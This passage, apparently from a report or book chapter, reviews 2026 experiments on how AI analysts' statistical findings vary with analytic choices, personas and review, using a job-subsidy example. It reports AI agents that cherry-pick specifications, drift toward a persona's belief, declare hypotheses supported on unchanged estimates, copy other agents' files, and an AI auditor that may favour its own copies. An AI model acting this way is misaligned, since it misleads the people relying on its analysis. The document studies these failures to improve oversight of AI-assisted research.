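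## How far AI analysts' answers depend on their choice of analysis

In the subsidy example, the adviser always has three models to compare. But an AI analyst that carries out a whole study normally settles on one model and reports one estimate, so the reader never learns what other models would have shown. In 2026, several research teams measured how much this choice affects the answer by giving many AI analysts the same data and the same question.

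The design comes from experiments with human analysts. In 2018, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin, and 20 of them found significant evidence of bias. Later, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes and disagreed even about the direction of the effect. When 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about a futures market, their estimates differed by about as much as a single team's standard error. The broadest experiment so far, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), had at least five analysts recheck one claim from each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a set tolerance. According to *Same Data, Different Results*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, inexperience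 doesn't explain this, since analysts with years of statistical practice often disagreed too.

### Five thousand analyses of three datasets

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three questions: the one about referees, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that match their ideology more closely. For each one, they specified exactly which quantity to estimate, so that every analyst would answer the same question. Each analyst then cleaned the data, chose its variables and statistical method, and wrote a report. The analysts ran on four language models, two versions of Claude and two of Qwen.

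A separate AI auditor read the full record of every run and passed 3,303 of them, or 67%. The others had faults such as invented results, an estimate of the wrong quantity or a missing margin of error. The estimates that passed still differed. On the television question, they ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as how many control variables to include and how to combine survey years.

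Each analyst's instructions also gave it one of five personas, which described the attitude it should take. One was neutral, one expected the hypothesis to be false and one expected it to be true. The other two told the analyst to search for specifications that supported the hypothesis, and the stronger version added that the user did not care how. Analysts with this strongest persona declared the hypothesis supported more often than those with the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 points on the programming question. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs in which the analyst was told to search for support, and about 22% of the rest. The gap was therefore smaller among the runs that passed, but some of it remained.

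These swings mostly reflect AI analysts following instructions to cherry-pick. Answers differed only modestly between analysts that expected the hypothesis to be false and those that expected it to be true. This evidence suggests that a minister who remarks that the subsidy probably works would shift the answer much less than one who asks for the strongest possible case for it.

The audit may also have been uneven, because the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. Under the three personas that were not told to search, it rejected 3 to 8% of the runs by its own copies and 13 to 31% of the runs by the other models. Sonnet may have done better work as an analyst, but as the auditor it could also have overlooked errors that it would have made itself.

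In another test, the AI analysts received the written method of one human team from the referee experiment, and their estimates clustered around that team's result. So a client can narrow the spread of estimates by giving more detailed instructions, but a narrower spread doesn't show that the prescribed method is right.

### One choice and two opposite answers

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, repeated the finance experiment's design with 150 copies of Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. The agents analysed ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the American stock market, and estimated the yearly change in six features of that trading. The pilot cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while the original experiment with human teams took the equivalent of 27 years of work.

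One hypothesis concerned trading volume. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. This one choice explained 95% of the variance among the 150 estimates. All 150 were statistically significant, so a reader of only one report would have had no reason to suspect that another agent had found the opposite.

Both answers are correct, because the price of the fund's shares rose over the decade. The agents disagreed about what "volume" means. As with the question of whether the subsidy "works", the problem comes more from an ambiguous question than from doubt about the model.

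A more technical choice, which few ministers could settle by clarifying their question, also reversed an answer. Many agents used autocorrelation, which measures how well one price change predicts the next, to judge whether the market had become more efficient. The median estimate was +1.6% a year among agents that ignored the sign of the correlation and -0.6% among those that kept it.

The 95% figure is the highest of the six. For the other hypotheses, the most influential choice explained between 14% and 88% of the variance, so an adviser can't assume that one decision accounts for most of the disagreement.

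### Peer review and imitation

Gao and Xiao then tested whether the agents would converge if they criticised each other's work. Each agent revised its report after receiving written comments from two AI reviewers. Of the agents, 42% changed how they measured something, but the spread of estimates (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) changed by less than 11% for every hypothesis. The agents were about as likely to move away from the middle of the group as towards it.

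In the last stage, the agents read the five reports with the highest ratings and revised their own again. This time, the spread fell by 80 to 99% within the groups of agents that converged on a measure, but they seem to have been copying. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the top reports had contained a convincing argument for one measure, the agents should have moved toward it. In earlier trial runs, some agents had also found and copied other agents' files, so the researchers had to isolate them from each other.

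If several AI analysts discuss a policy until they agree, the discussion could remove the visible disagreement without reducing the structural uncertainty.

### Fewer kinds of analysis than human teams

All 150 agents estimated change over time by fitting a straight trend line. In the human experiment, 58% of teams instead averaged the relative changes from one period to the next. Gao and Xiao suggest that the wording of their instructions may have favoured a trend line.

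Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, found a similar pattern when they gave another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the same task as the 164 human teams. The AI estimates varied less than the human estimates and, for hypotheses that required more judgement, centred on different values. Some human teams removed outliers or left out the opening and closing periods of trading, but the AI analysts rarely did either. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices.

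Part of this may come from the set-up. The data were confidential, so the AI wrote its programs from a description and never saw the trades, which would make strange values harder to notice. Variety among the human analysts also isn't always an advantage. In a short summary of the work, also called *AI "Errors"*, Menkveld (2026) points out that some human estimates showed declines of more than 100,000% a year. The AI analysts avoided the method that produced them. A narrow range of methods therefore doesn't prove error, but it does mean that the spread among AI analysts can understate how much reasonable people would disagree.

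### How a stated belief changes the result

Among 42 teams that studied immigration and welfare and stated a position on immigration, those in favour of immigration tended to find that it raises support for welfare programmes, and those against tended to find that it lowers support. On average, the two groups' estimates of the effect of a one-percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population differed by 2.8 percentage points.

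Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether AI analysts would reproduce this gap. They gave 20 agents a persona that favoured immigration and 20 a persona that opposed it. Every agent had the same data and was told to analyse them rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result. The gap between the two groups was 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. Agents with opposing beliefs also reported different results about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

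The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship with support for welfare. The two groups of agents still reported opposite effects, with a gap of 0.8 points, so an agent's belief can produce a finding even when the data contain no relationship.

The gap developed in two stages, exploration and selection. Over ten rounds, each agent fitted ten specifications at a time, looked at the results and decided what to try next. It then chose one of the 100 as its main finding.

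The two groups' results were almost identical at the start of exploration and gradually diverged. In one case, two agents fitted nearly the same simple regression and got a small negative effect. The agent that opposed immigration treated this as evidence, while the agent that favoured it suspected that other differences between countries were distorting the result and planned to compare each country only with itself over time. The groups also came to prefer different measures of immigration, with the agents that favoured immigration using yearly arrivals more often. Specifications that used arrivals gave positive effects more often than those that used the number of immigrants already living in a country, which mostly gave negative ones.

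Agents widened the gap further when they chose which specification to report. On all four questions, the specification an agent reported fitted its persona better than the average specification from its last round.

In the subsidy example, this could happen without any dishonesty. An AI analyst that expects the subsidy to succeed fits Model A, gets +8 and stops. One that expects it to fail also gets +8, but suspects displacement, looks for data on competitors and gets +2 from Model B. A careful economist might do either, but only the second analyst questioned the +8.

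### Why reviewers did not catch it

An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reported analyses, or 86%, and the results above include only those. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics also judged each of 40 analyses, and a majority passed 31 of them, or 78%. The reviewers decided whether each analysis contained an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. They read a summary of the one specification the agent had chosen and knew nothing about the other 99.

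Miao and colleagues conclude that the opposing results came from sound analyses. The pass rates support this only moderately, because the reviewers often disagreed about which analyses were sound. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority in 28 of the 40 cases (70%). Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of the analyses would agree about that often even if their verdicts were unrelated (0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 ≈ 0.70). Some errors may therefore have passed both reviews.

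A review of the final report offers a minister little protection, whether the reviewers miss errors or the report has none.

The researchers also collected the specifications that the agents had tried, added those of a neutral persona, and kept the 4,392 that passed the AI review. About 71% of these gave a negative effect. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval from a single specification. The ratio is similar for the subsidy, where the standard deviation across the three estimates is 4.9 (the square root of 24), about 2.4 times the standard deviation of 2 within each model. Miao and colleagues use their collection to calculate an "m-value", which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run.

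### A study that found stable estimates

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used data from the same immigration experiment and found that a stated belief had almost no effect on the estimates. They ran the programming agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each with neutral instructions, then repeated the runs with instructions that described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Both agents' average estimate was -0.008 standard deviations with the neutral instructions and -0.007 with the stated belief.

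The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How agents received the belief | In their instructions, with a reminder before each of ten rounds | In one opening statement |
| Comparison | Agents for immigration and agents against it | Agents against immigration and agents with no stated belief |
| Estimates counted | The one that each agent selected | The average of all those in a run |
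| Language models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |

The choice of which estimates to count probably matters most, because it would produce a contrast even if the agents had behaved identically. Averaging every specification in a run leaves out the selection stage. It also dilutes any drift during exploration, since early specifications count as much as late ones.

If beliefs for and against immigration shift the estimates equally far in opposite directions, an experiment that compares one side with a neutral agent will show only half the gap between the two sides. Miao and colleagues' personas also told agents to approach the analysis from their own perspective, and each round began with an instruction to recall it. These reminders may have strengthened the effect they measured, since they emphasize a belief more than a single mention would, though they are still far from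 an order to cherry-pick.

The choice of language model is a less convincing explanation. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they replaced Claude with GPT-5.4, so the effect isn't limited to one company's agent. Neither experiment can rule out that newer models would be less affected.

Judging by the agents' final verdicts, the disagreement seems smaller than it does from the averages. With the stated belief, Claude Code runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 5 out of 20, and Codex runs rose from 3 to 4. Both changes are in the direction of the belief but could easily be chance. Twenty runs are also too few to rule out a moderate effect.

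### When the conclusion moves and the estimates do not

Alizadeh and colleagues found a much larger effect when they told the agents to try several defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, and Codex did so in 5, up from 3. But Claude Code's estimates changed little. The share that was significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be due to chance.

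So Claude Code had drawn a different conclusion from much the same numbers. Someone who read only the conclusions would have thought the evidence had reversed, even though they would have found almost nothing wrong if they had checked the estimates.

The researchers attribute this mainly to missing decision rules. With neutral instructions, many of Claude Code's plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. When Claude Code was told to select favourable results, 12 of the 20 plans had no such rule, up from 9. Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because 18 runs declared support, including at least 6 of the 8 that had a rule. An agent that writes its own rule can make it easy to satisfy, so a rule probably protects the minister better if someone else sets it. For the subsidy, the minister could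 specify before the analysis that full expansion requires an average effect above 1,000 jobs.

### What one run or fifty runs can tell a minister

An AI analyst that happens to use Model A will report 8,000 extra jobs, and the minister can't tell from the report that another run might have found 2,000.

Rerunning the analysis costs little and sometimes reveals that the answer depends on the choice of model. Suppose an AI analyst uses Model A in 90% of runs, because comparing similar firms is standard practice, and Model B in the other 10%. Fifty runs would then produce about 45 estimates of +8 and 5 of +2. The minister would at least learn that displacement matters. But the average would be 7.4, and the variance between the runs' central estimates would be 0.9 × 0.1 × 6² = 3.24, compared with 24 when the three models have equal weight. The 90% is only how often the analyst uses Model A, and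 gives no reason to think that Model A is 90% likely to be right.

If all fifty runs used Model A, they would agree almost perfectly. But if the AI analyst would use Model A whether or not displacement is important, their agreement is equally likely in both cases, so a Bayesian would not change the models' weights.

In their pilot, Gao and Xiao gave the trading task to 35 Codex agents as a check, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. Only 60 of the 150 Claude Code agents did. A client who had used only Codex would have seen near-unanimous agreement that volume was falling.

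Using several language models therefore helps to vary the analyses. Even two models from the same company can choose different methods. 87% of the agents that ran on Claude Sonnet measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, while every agent that ran on the larger Claude Opus used another measure. But different models also make similar choices. Alizadeh and colleagues compared specifications on 174 analytic choices, using an index that is 1 when two specifications are identical. The median similarity between Claude Code and Codex was 0.55, while their similarity to the human teams was 0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex. Fitting many specifications doesn't guarantee variety either. Claude Code fitted about 53 per run and the human teams about 16, but only 10% of its runs included eastern European countries, compared with 25% of the teams.

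Agreement between analysts is stronger evidence when they have made different choices. In Gao and Xiao's pilot, the agents disagreed about whether to use logarithms to estimate the trend in the quoted spread, the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell. But their estimates were close, with a median of -6.2% a year for both Claude Code and Codex. If an AI adviser found that the subsidy created about 5,000 jobs both with and without displacement, that would be evidence that this choice doesn't matter. The adviser should therefore report which choices varied between runs as well as how many runs agreed.

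In some policy research, the choice of language model is an analytic choice. Economists who study how AI affects employment often have a language model score how exposed each job is to AI, then use the scores as data. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models score the same tasks and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The estimated effect at county level was either negative and significant or positive and insignificant, depending on which model supplied the scores. Repeating the statistical analysis with only one set of scores would not have revealed this difference.

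### How far these results apply

The exact percentages will soon be out of date. These experiments used models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and their successors may make fewer mistakes or behave differently. Better models should reduce the part of the spread that comes from errors, but they are less likely to converge where several methods are defensible. When Gao and Xiao used newer models for agentic multiverse analysis, in which agents list the defensible choices and run them systematically, the models still differed on which significance test to use when textbooks don't settle the question.

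Few researchers have checked how stable their own AI-assisted results are. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI agents to test how much published finance findings depend on analytic choices. It analysed each paper once, used a single agent to rate the analytic options, and states that other agents might have produced different results.

Most of the questions in these experiments come from well-known studies, which may have been in the models' training data. In Bertran and colleagues' early trials, some AI analysts repeated the published findings about referees without analysing the data. AI analysts would have no published findings to repeat about a new subsidy, so their estimates of its effect might vary more than those in the experiments.

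The spread among specifications can overstate structural uncertainty when it includes bad analyses or answers to different readings of the question, and understate it when every analyst shares an assumption or lacks the same data. Suppose the government's records cover subsidised firms and their competitors but not the taxes that pay for the scheme. AI analysts could then run thousands of specifications with estimates between +2 and +8, and none would produce Model C's estimate of -4.

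## Measuring and reporting the dependence on analytic choices

A minister who receives one estimate needs to know what other defensible analyses would have found, and which analytic choices change the result. Researchers can find this out with multiverse analysis, a method about ten years old, but few teams use it because it takes so much skilled work. In 2026, several groups gave most of that work to AI agents.

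### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

In a multiverse analysis, the analyst lists the defensible options for each analytic choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. A specification curve, a common way to display them, plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with marks under each one to show which options produced it.

Suppose the adviser on the job subsidy has three choices to make. It can use Model A, B or C. It can keep the largest firms in the data or drop them, and dropping them lowers every estimate by 1,000 jobs. It can measure employment after one year or after two, and waiting two years raises every estimate by 1,000 jobs. These choices give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications.

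| Model | All firms, one year | Without largest firms, one year | All firms, two years | Without largest firms, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | -4 | -5 | -3 | -4 |

The specification curve rises in three steps, one for each model, and eight of the twelve estimates are positive. The choice of model accounts for 98% of the variance in the estimates (24 of 24.5). How the minister's economists treat the largest firms would not change the advice.

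Eight out of twelve doesn't mean a two-in-three chance that the subsidy creates jobs. The share, like an equally weighted average, changes if one model has more variants than the others.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues use a multiverse to judge how unusual a single reported result is. Their m-value is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of specifications with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it).

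An m-value describes what would happen if other analyses were applied to the same data, whereas a p-value describes what would happen if the same analysis were applied to other samples. If an analyst reports +8 from Model A, three of the twelve specifications give 8 or more, so m = 2 × 3/12 = 0.5, while the p-value is below 0.001. If another analyst reports -4 from Model C, m is again 0.5 and the p-value is just under 0.05. The two results contradict each other even though both are statistically significant and neither is unusual among defensible analyses, so a high m-value is no sign that a claim is right.

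With only twelve specifications, m can't fall below 2/12 = 0.17 for any result in the table, so the method needs a large multiverse. Miao and colleagues build one with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. Given a dataset and a question, a language model writes personas with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one. Agents with each persona then explore the data, as in the immigration experiment, and log every specification they fit. Other agents repair faulty analyses and reject those with serious errors. Anyone can then use the distribution of results to calculate the m-value of any claim about the same question. The whole procedure cost about $100 for the immigration question.

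The researchers used the m-value to check 897 specifications that 42 human teams had reported on immigration and support for welfare. If these had been typical draws from the agents' distribution, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did, and 1.8% were below 0.01. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the humans' had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. One team's estimate was more than 12 standard errors below zero, so its p-value was close to zero, but its m-value was 0.03.

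Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but it could also mean that the agents explored too little. Only about 80% of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that the agents had also used, and a team using a method the agents didn't try can get an extreme result without having searched for one. When the researchers rebuilt the distribution with another company's agent, the two versions agreed on 93% of the results with m below 0.05. The finding is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one company's model, but both agents could have missed the same specifications.

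The m-value also depends on how often the agents use each model. Suppose they fitted Model A in 90 specifications, Model B in 9 and Model C in one. Model C's estimate of -4 would then have an m-value of 0.02 because the agents rarely considered taxes. A low m-value is a good reason to ask an analyst what they did differently, but it isn't evidence that they were wrong to do it.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, raise the related objection that the result depends on the personas, which Miao and colleagues partly concede. Adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make a previously unusual negative estimate look ordinary. The personas may also be losing their effect. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents on the two sides again reported opposing results, but the gap disappeared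 with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. This is good for anyone who commissions an analysis, but it removes the main source of variety in Agentic Bootstrap.

### Agentic multiverse analysis

Gao and Xiao saw that most of the 150 agents in their trading experiment rediscovered the same few choices. In their method, agentic multiverse analysis, one agent therefore lists the choices and others do the checking.

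The input is a published study with its data and code. An agent first reproduces the published estimates, and nothing else starts until it succeeds. A second agent lists the analytic choices and their options, with between 138 and 266 options per study. A third agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. A valid option must estimate the quantity that the study's claim is about, suit the study's design, and not duplicate another option. The third agent also decides which significance test will count. It makes these decisions before anyone has calculated an alternative estimate, so it can't favour options because of their results.

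Another agent then runs a grid of 100 to 250 combinations, and a separate agent checks the code. Across ten studies, these checks found five errors serious enough to invalidate results and about 40 other major ones. In one case, an agent had built a flawed placebo test. Such a test looks for an effect where there should be none, but the real effect had contaminated this one. The last agents compare the results with the published text and write the report. At the start, a person reviews one file, which states the claim under test. The median study took 3.2 hours of agent time and cost $56.

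The main outputs are the share of specifications with the published sign and the share that are also statistically significant, which Gao and Xiao call the survival rate. They also report how much the survival rate differs between the options for each choice. In the subsidy multiverse, the claim is that the subsidy significantly raises employment. The estimate has the published sign in 8 of 12 specifications (67%), and the claim survives in 4 (33%). It survives in every specification that uses Model A and in none that uses Model B or C, a difference of 100 percentage points. The other two choices make no difference to survival.

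The ten studies came from a leading management journal and produced 1,755 estimates. Gao and Xiao kept the studies anonymous. Studies D and F each have two sets of results.

| Study | Published sign | Published sign and significant | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | Which control variables to include |
| B | 72% | 9% | How to group observations for standard errors |
| C | 95% | 3% | How to group observations for standard errors |
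| D | 99% / 40% | 78% / 7% | A subsample chosen by what happened after the policy |
| E | 22% | 0% | Using already-treated units as a comparison |
| F | 100% / 68% | 67% / 20% | The form of the treatment variable |
| G | 95% | 17% | How to clean the sample, and the significance test |
| H | 77% | 0% | The significance test |
| I | 64% | 10% | Allowing for different trends between groups |
| J | 93% | 47% | A placebo test on the period before treatment |

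The published effect usually kept its direction but often lost its statistical significance, and a common reason was that the observations were grouped. If a government subsidizes whole regions, firms in the same region share a local economy, so a thousand firms in ten regions may provide little more information than ten observations. Study C treated its data as if they contained many more independent observations than groups. When the agents grouped observations at the level where the treatment was assigned, the p-value of its main result rose from below 0.001 to 0.15.

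Gao and Xiao describe the choices most able to overturn a conclusion as "largely unmentioned" in the published texts, but they give no count. In five of the ten studies, the text made a specific claim about robustness that the study's own data did not support. One stated that grouping at the treatment level didn't change the results, but every headline result lost its significance when the agents grouped the data that way. When researchers had named and defended an important choice, however, the assessment often supported them. A reader can therefore learn something from which choices a report discusses.

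A true effect can have a low survival rate because the sample is small, and a high rate can also mislead. Study J's conclusion survived in 91 specifications, but 90 of those also found an "effect" in the period before the supposed cause occurred. The ten studies were not a random sample, so their survival rates don't measure how fragile published research is in general.

### Correcting for a search that has already happened

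A multiverse analysis shows what other analyses would have found. An AI analyst may also have looked at several results before picking one, which makes the chosen result's p-value too small.

Gunsilius and colleagues measured how serious this can be by simulating trials of an employment support programme. Each dataset had 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme, and nine outcomes measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They prompted each AI model for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant effect in 54% of its datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

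An agent can find a statistically significant result with ordinary analytic choices. Nine outcomes measured at two dates give 18 tests. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, at least one would be significant at the 5% level in 1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60% of datasets. The agents could also choose subgroups and control variables.

The correction follows from conditional probability. Let u be the p-value that the agent reported and q the analysis it chose. The correct p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable, if there is no effect, among the datasets on which the agent would have chosen q. By Bayes' rule,

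P(p ≤ u | q chosen) = P(p ≤ u) × P(q chosen | p ≤ u) / P(q chosen).

When there is no effect, a valid p-value falls at or below u with probability u. The corrected p-value is therefore u × λ, where

λ = P(q chosen | p ≤ u) / P(q chosen).

Gunsilius and colleagues call λ the selection multiplier. If the agent would choose the same analysis whatever the data showed, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. If the agent chooses it only when the result is favourable, λ is 1/u and the corrected p-value is 1.

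Nobody can work out λ by reading an AI analyst's instructions, but an AI analyst, unlike a human one, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. The inputs to the procedure are the original prompt, the data, and the program that the agent wrote for its chosen analysis. The researcher draws many smaller samples from the data and runs the program on each. This sorts the samples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at most u, and the rest. A fresh copy of the agent then analyses each sample from the beginning, and the researcher counts how often it chooses the same analysis. Call this share a₁ among the favourable samples and a₀ among the rest. Since a fraction u of all datasets would be favourable if there were no effect,

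λ = a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

In one test, GPT-6-Luna received the immigration data and a request from a fictional pro-immigration think tank for its most compelling finding. It reported that support for government help for the unemployed was lower in countries with more immigrants (p = 0.0123). The copies chose this analysis in 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 others, so a₁ is 0.158 and a₀ is 0.064. The formula gives λ = 0.158/0.0652 = 2.42 and a corrected p-value of 0.030, which matches the published 0.0299 after rounding. The result is still significant, but the evidence for it is weaker.

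If an AI analyst reported that the subsidy raised employment with a weaker p-value of 0.03, and the multiplier was also 2.42, the corrected p-value would be 0.03 × 2.42 ≈ 0.07, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The multiplier depends on the agent, the prompt, the data and the p-value, so an adviser has to estimate it again each time. In the simulated trials, the median multiplier for GPT-6-Luna was 17 to 19.

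The finding about unemployment support also had an m-value of 0.23 among 811 analyses by agents that supported, opposed or were neutral on immigration. So it was an ordinary result for this question, but the agent was more than twice as likely to report it when it was significant. An adviser could usefully give both figures.

With 640 replays for each simulated dataset, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, close to the intended 5%. On data from three real studies with a fake treatment, the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%. However, the correction also reduced power. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test found a significant effect in about half of the datasets, compared with 79% for a test of employment that the researchers had fixed in advance. Also, in 19 of the 99 simulated datasets without an effect, none of the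 640 replays used the original analysis, so the method couldn't estimate the corrected p-value. If the minister already knows the question, it is better to settle the analysis before anyone sees the data.

The agents' own corrections for multiple testing were no substitute. Three of the four adjusted nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests they had run, but no agent gave an adjusted p-value as its headline result. The adjustments also depended on how many tests the agent ran. GPT-6.1-Sol counted from 6 to 194 tests on different samples of data about fast-food restaurants and the minimum wage.

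The replay method requires an agent to choose in roughly the same way on small samples as on the full data, and to describe its analysis accurately. It also doesn't account for someone reading the first result and asking the agent to try again, which ministers and their staff are likely to do. Most importantly for the subsidy, it corrects the statistical uncertainty but not the structural uncertainty. An AI analyst that uses Model A every time has a multiplier of 1, so its p-value needs no correction, but that p-value still depends on the assumption that the subsidy displaces nobody.

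### Finding choices that are not on the list

A multiverse analysis can vary only the choices that someone has listed. Bertran and colleagues sorted the AI analysts' decisions about the referee data into 21 fixed categories. About a third of 1,120 recorded decisions, from 207 analyses, fitted none of them.

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) builds the list from the analysts' code instead. Given a collection of programs and written reports, a language model labels each line of code as part of a decision or not, and links each decision to any sentence in the report that describes it. The system then groups decisions that do the same thing to the data, even if the analysts worded them differently. If one competent analyst could use two options in the same program, the system treats them as belonging to different choices rather than as alternatives. A person reviews uncertain cases.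 The resulting map of choices links every entry to lines of code.

The team applied the system to 204 of the AI analyses and 19 human ones. It found 17 choices that arose in at least a quarter of the analyses and substantially divided them. How an AI analyst calculated standard errors had the most influence on whether it declared the hypothesis supported. However, the 17 choices together left most of the disagreement unexplained. When tested on analyses held back from the fitting, they predicted only about 26% of the variation in these verdicts and about 3% of the variation in the estimates.

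Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report. An adviser disclosing its choices should therefore work from the code it ran, not from its own summary.

Some choices can't be settled with data. For example, whether the subsidy is worthwhile depends partly on whether a job for a young person counts the same as one for somebody near retirement. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to questions like this, including "Should we fear death?" Its system turns such a question into a tree of decisions, such as whether death is annihilation or a transition to something else. The user picks an option at each decision, reaches an answer, and can go back to see where another choice would have led.

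One AI agent generates the tree, a second checks it and a third repairs it. The six checks include whether an option commits the user to more than its wording suggests, whether it contradicts earlier choices, and whether a reasonable option is missing. The researchers adjusted the system to each subject (philosophy, poetry and how AI assistants should answer risky requests) with the help of one expert, and the checks then matched the expert's verdicts on 91% of new test cases.

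Fifteen people tried the system and said it helped them see the decisions behind an answer. Their feedback is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the trees were complete. The philosophy trees had 60 decisions and 140 answers on average, too many for a minister to read. An adviser would have to pick out the few decisions that change the recommendation. A multiverse analysis does this by comparing estimates, but these trees have no estimates to compare.

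### Who decides what is defensible

All of these methods except the replay correction need someone to decide which analyses are good enough to include. Del Giudice and Gangestad, whom Balaji and colleagues cite, warn that a multiverse without such a filter can become an analytic "black hole". Suppose someone adds four specifications to the subsidy's twelve, and each of the new four compares subsidised firms with firms that were already going bankrupt and gives an estimate of +20. The standard deviation of the estimates rises from about 5 to 9, and the m-value of a +8 result rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Including invalid analyses can therefore make a suspicious claim look more typical.

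A filter that is too strict can do as much damage. If the reviewing agent rejects Model C because the evidence on taxes is weak, the eight remaining specifications all show a positive effect. The adviser could then truthfully report that the effect was positive in every valid specification, and the minister wouldn't know that the filter had removed the disagreement.

Reviewers disagree too much for their verdicts to count as neutral. Agreement among the human reviewers who checked analyses for Miao and colleagues averaged 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AI reviewers disagree too. Gao and Xiao had a model from a second company repeat the whole procedure on their ten studies, and it reached the same overall verdict as the first model on six. The two models gave the same rating to 66% of the options that both had listed.

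In Study H, the result depended heavily on one ruling, the choice of significance test. The original reviewing agent chose a test based on redrawing the study's random assignment, and no specification survived. The second model chose the kind of test the study itself had used, and 38% survived. Both tests are respectable, and Gao and Xiao say they answer different questions. In such a case, an adviser should report both figures and explain that they differ because of the choice of test.

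Rating options before calculating any estimates makes it harder to cheat, but it can't settle an honest disagreement. As a similar precaution, Balaji and colleagues don't show reviewers how an individual option would change the result. For a contested policy, letting each side propose options and object to the other side's before the grid runs would also help. Supporters of Model C could then defend it before anyone knew how much it mattered.

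### What every agent misses

A filter can only remove analyses, so an assumption that every agent shares remains after filtering. In the trading experiment, for example, the agents' combined results contained no sign of the method that most human teams had preferred.

Gao and Xiao found that leaving out an analytic option made published results look more robust in the cases they observed. The original agents allowed for different trends between groups in every specification for Study I, and 10% of their specifications survived. The second model never included this adjustment, and 46% of its specifications survived. Leaving out an option that favoured the published result could instead make that result look less robust.

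The researchers recommend combining lists from several companies' models. That would have caught the problem in Study I, because only one of the models missed the adjustment. It won't help with an idea missing from every list. The conceptual multiverse has an even narrower safeguard, since the agent that writes the options and the one that looks for missing options both run on Claude Sonnet 4.6. ForkSCOPE reads what analysts did, so it can't find a choice that all of them made the same way.

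The best remedy is probably to show the list to people with different interests before running any analyses. In the subsidy case, a competitor of the subsidised firms would bring up displacement, and a finance ministry official would ask who was paying for the subsidy.

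## What a faithful report of uncertainty would be faithful to

Multiverse analysis can show how much an estimate depends on the choice of model, but a minister will usually read only what the adviser writes about it. Suppose an AI adviser writes that the job subsidy "will probably raise employment". Whether "probably" is the right word depends on what it is supposed to match. It could match the adviser's confidence, meaning how consistently the adviser would give the same answer if asked again. It could match the adviser's analysis, including anything the adviser tried and dropped. Or it could match the disagreement among economists and their models about what the subsidy does.

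A report can match one of these three and misrepresent the others. Researchers have the most developed measure for the adviser's own confidence, but that confidence is the least useful of the three for structural uncertainty.

### The adviser's own confidence

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use a definition that Yona and other co-authors proposed in 2024. A language model expresses uncertainty faithfully if its wording is as confident as the model itself. To measure the model's intrinsic confidence in an assertion A, a researcher asks the same question k more times and counts the answers that contradict A:

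conf(A) = 1 − (number of contradicting answers) / k.

The decisiveness of the wording, dec(A), is the probability that a reader would give to A after seeing only the model's response. In practice, another language model estimates it. For a response R with n assertions,

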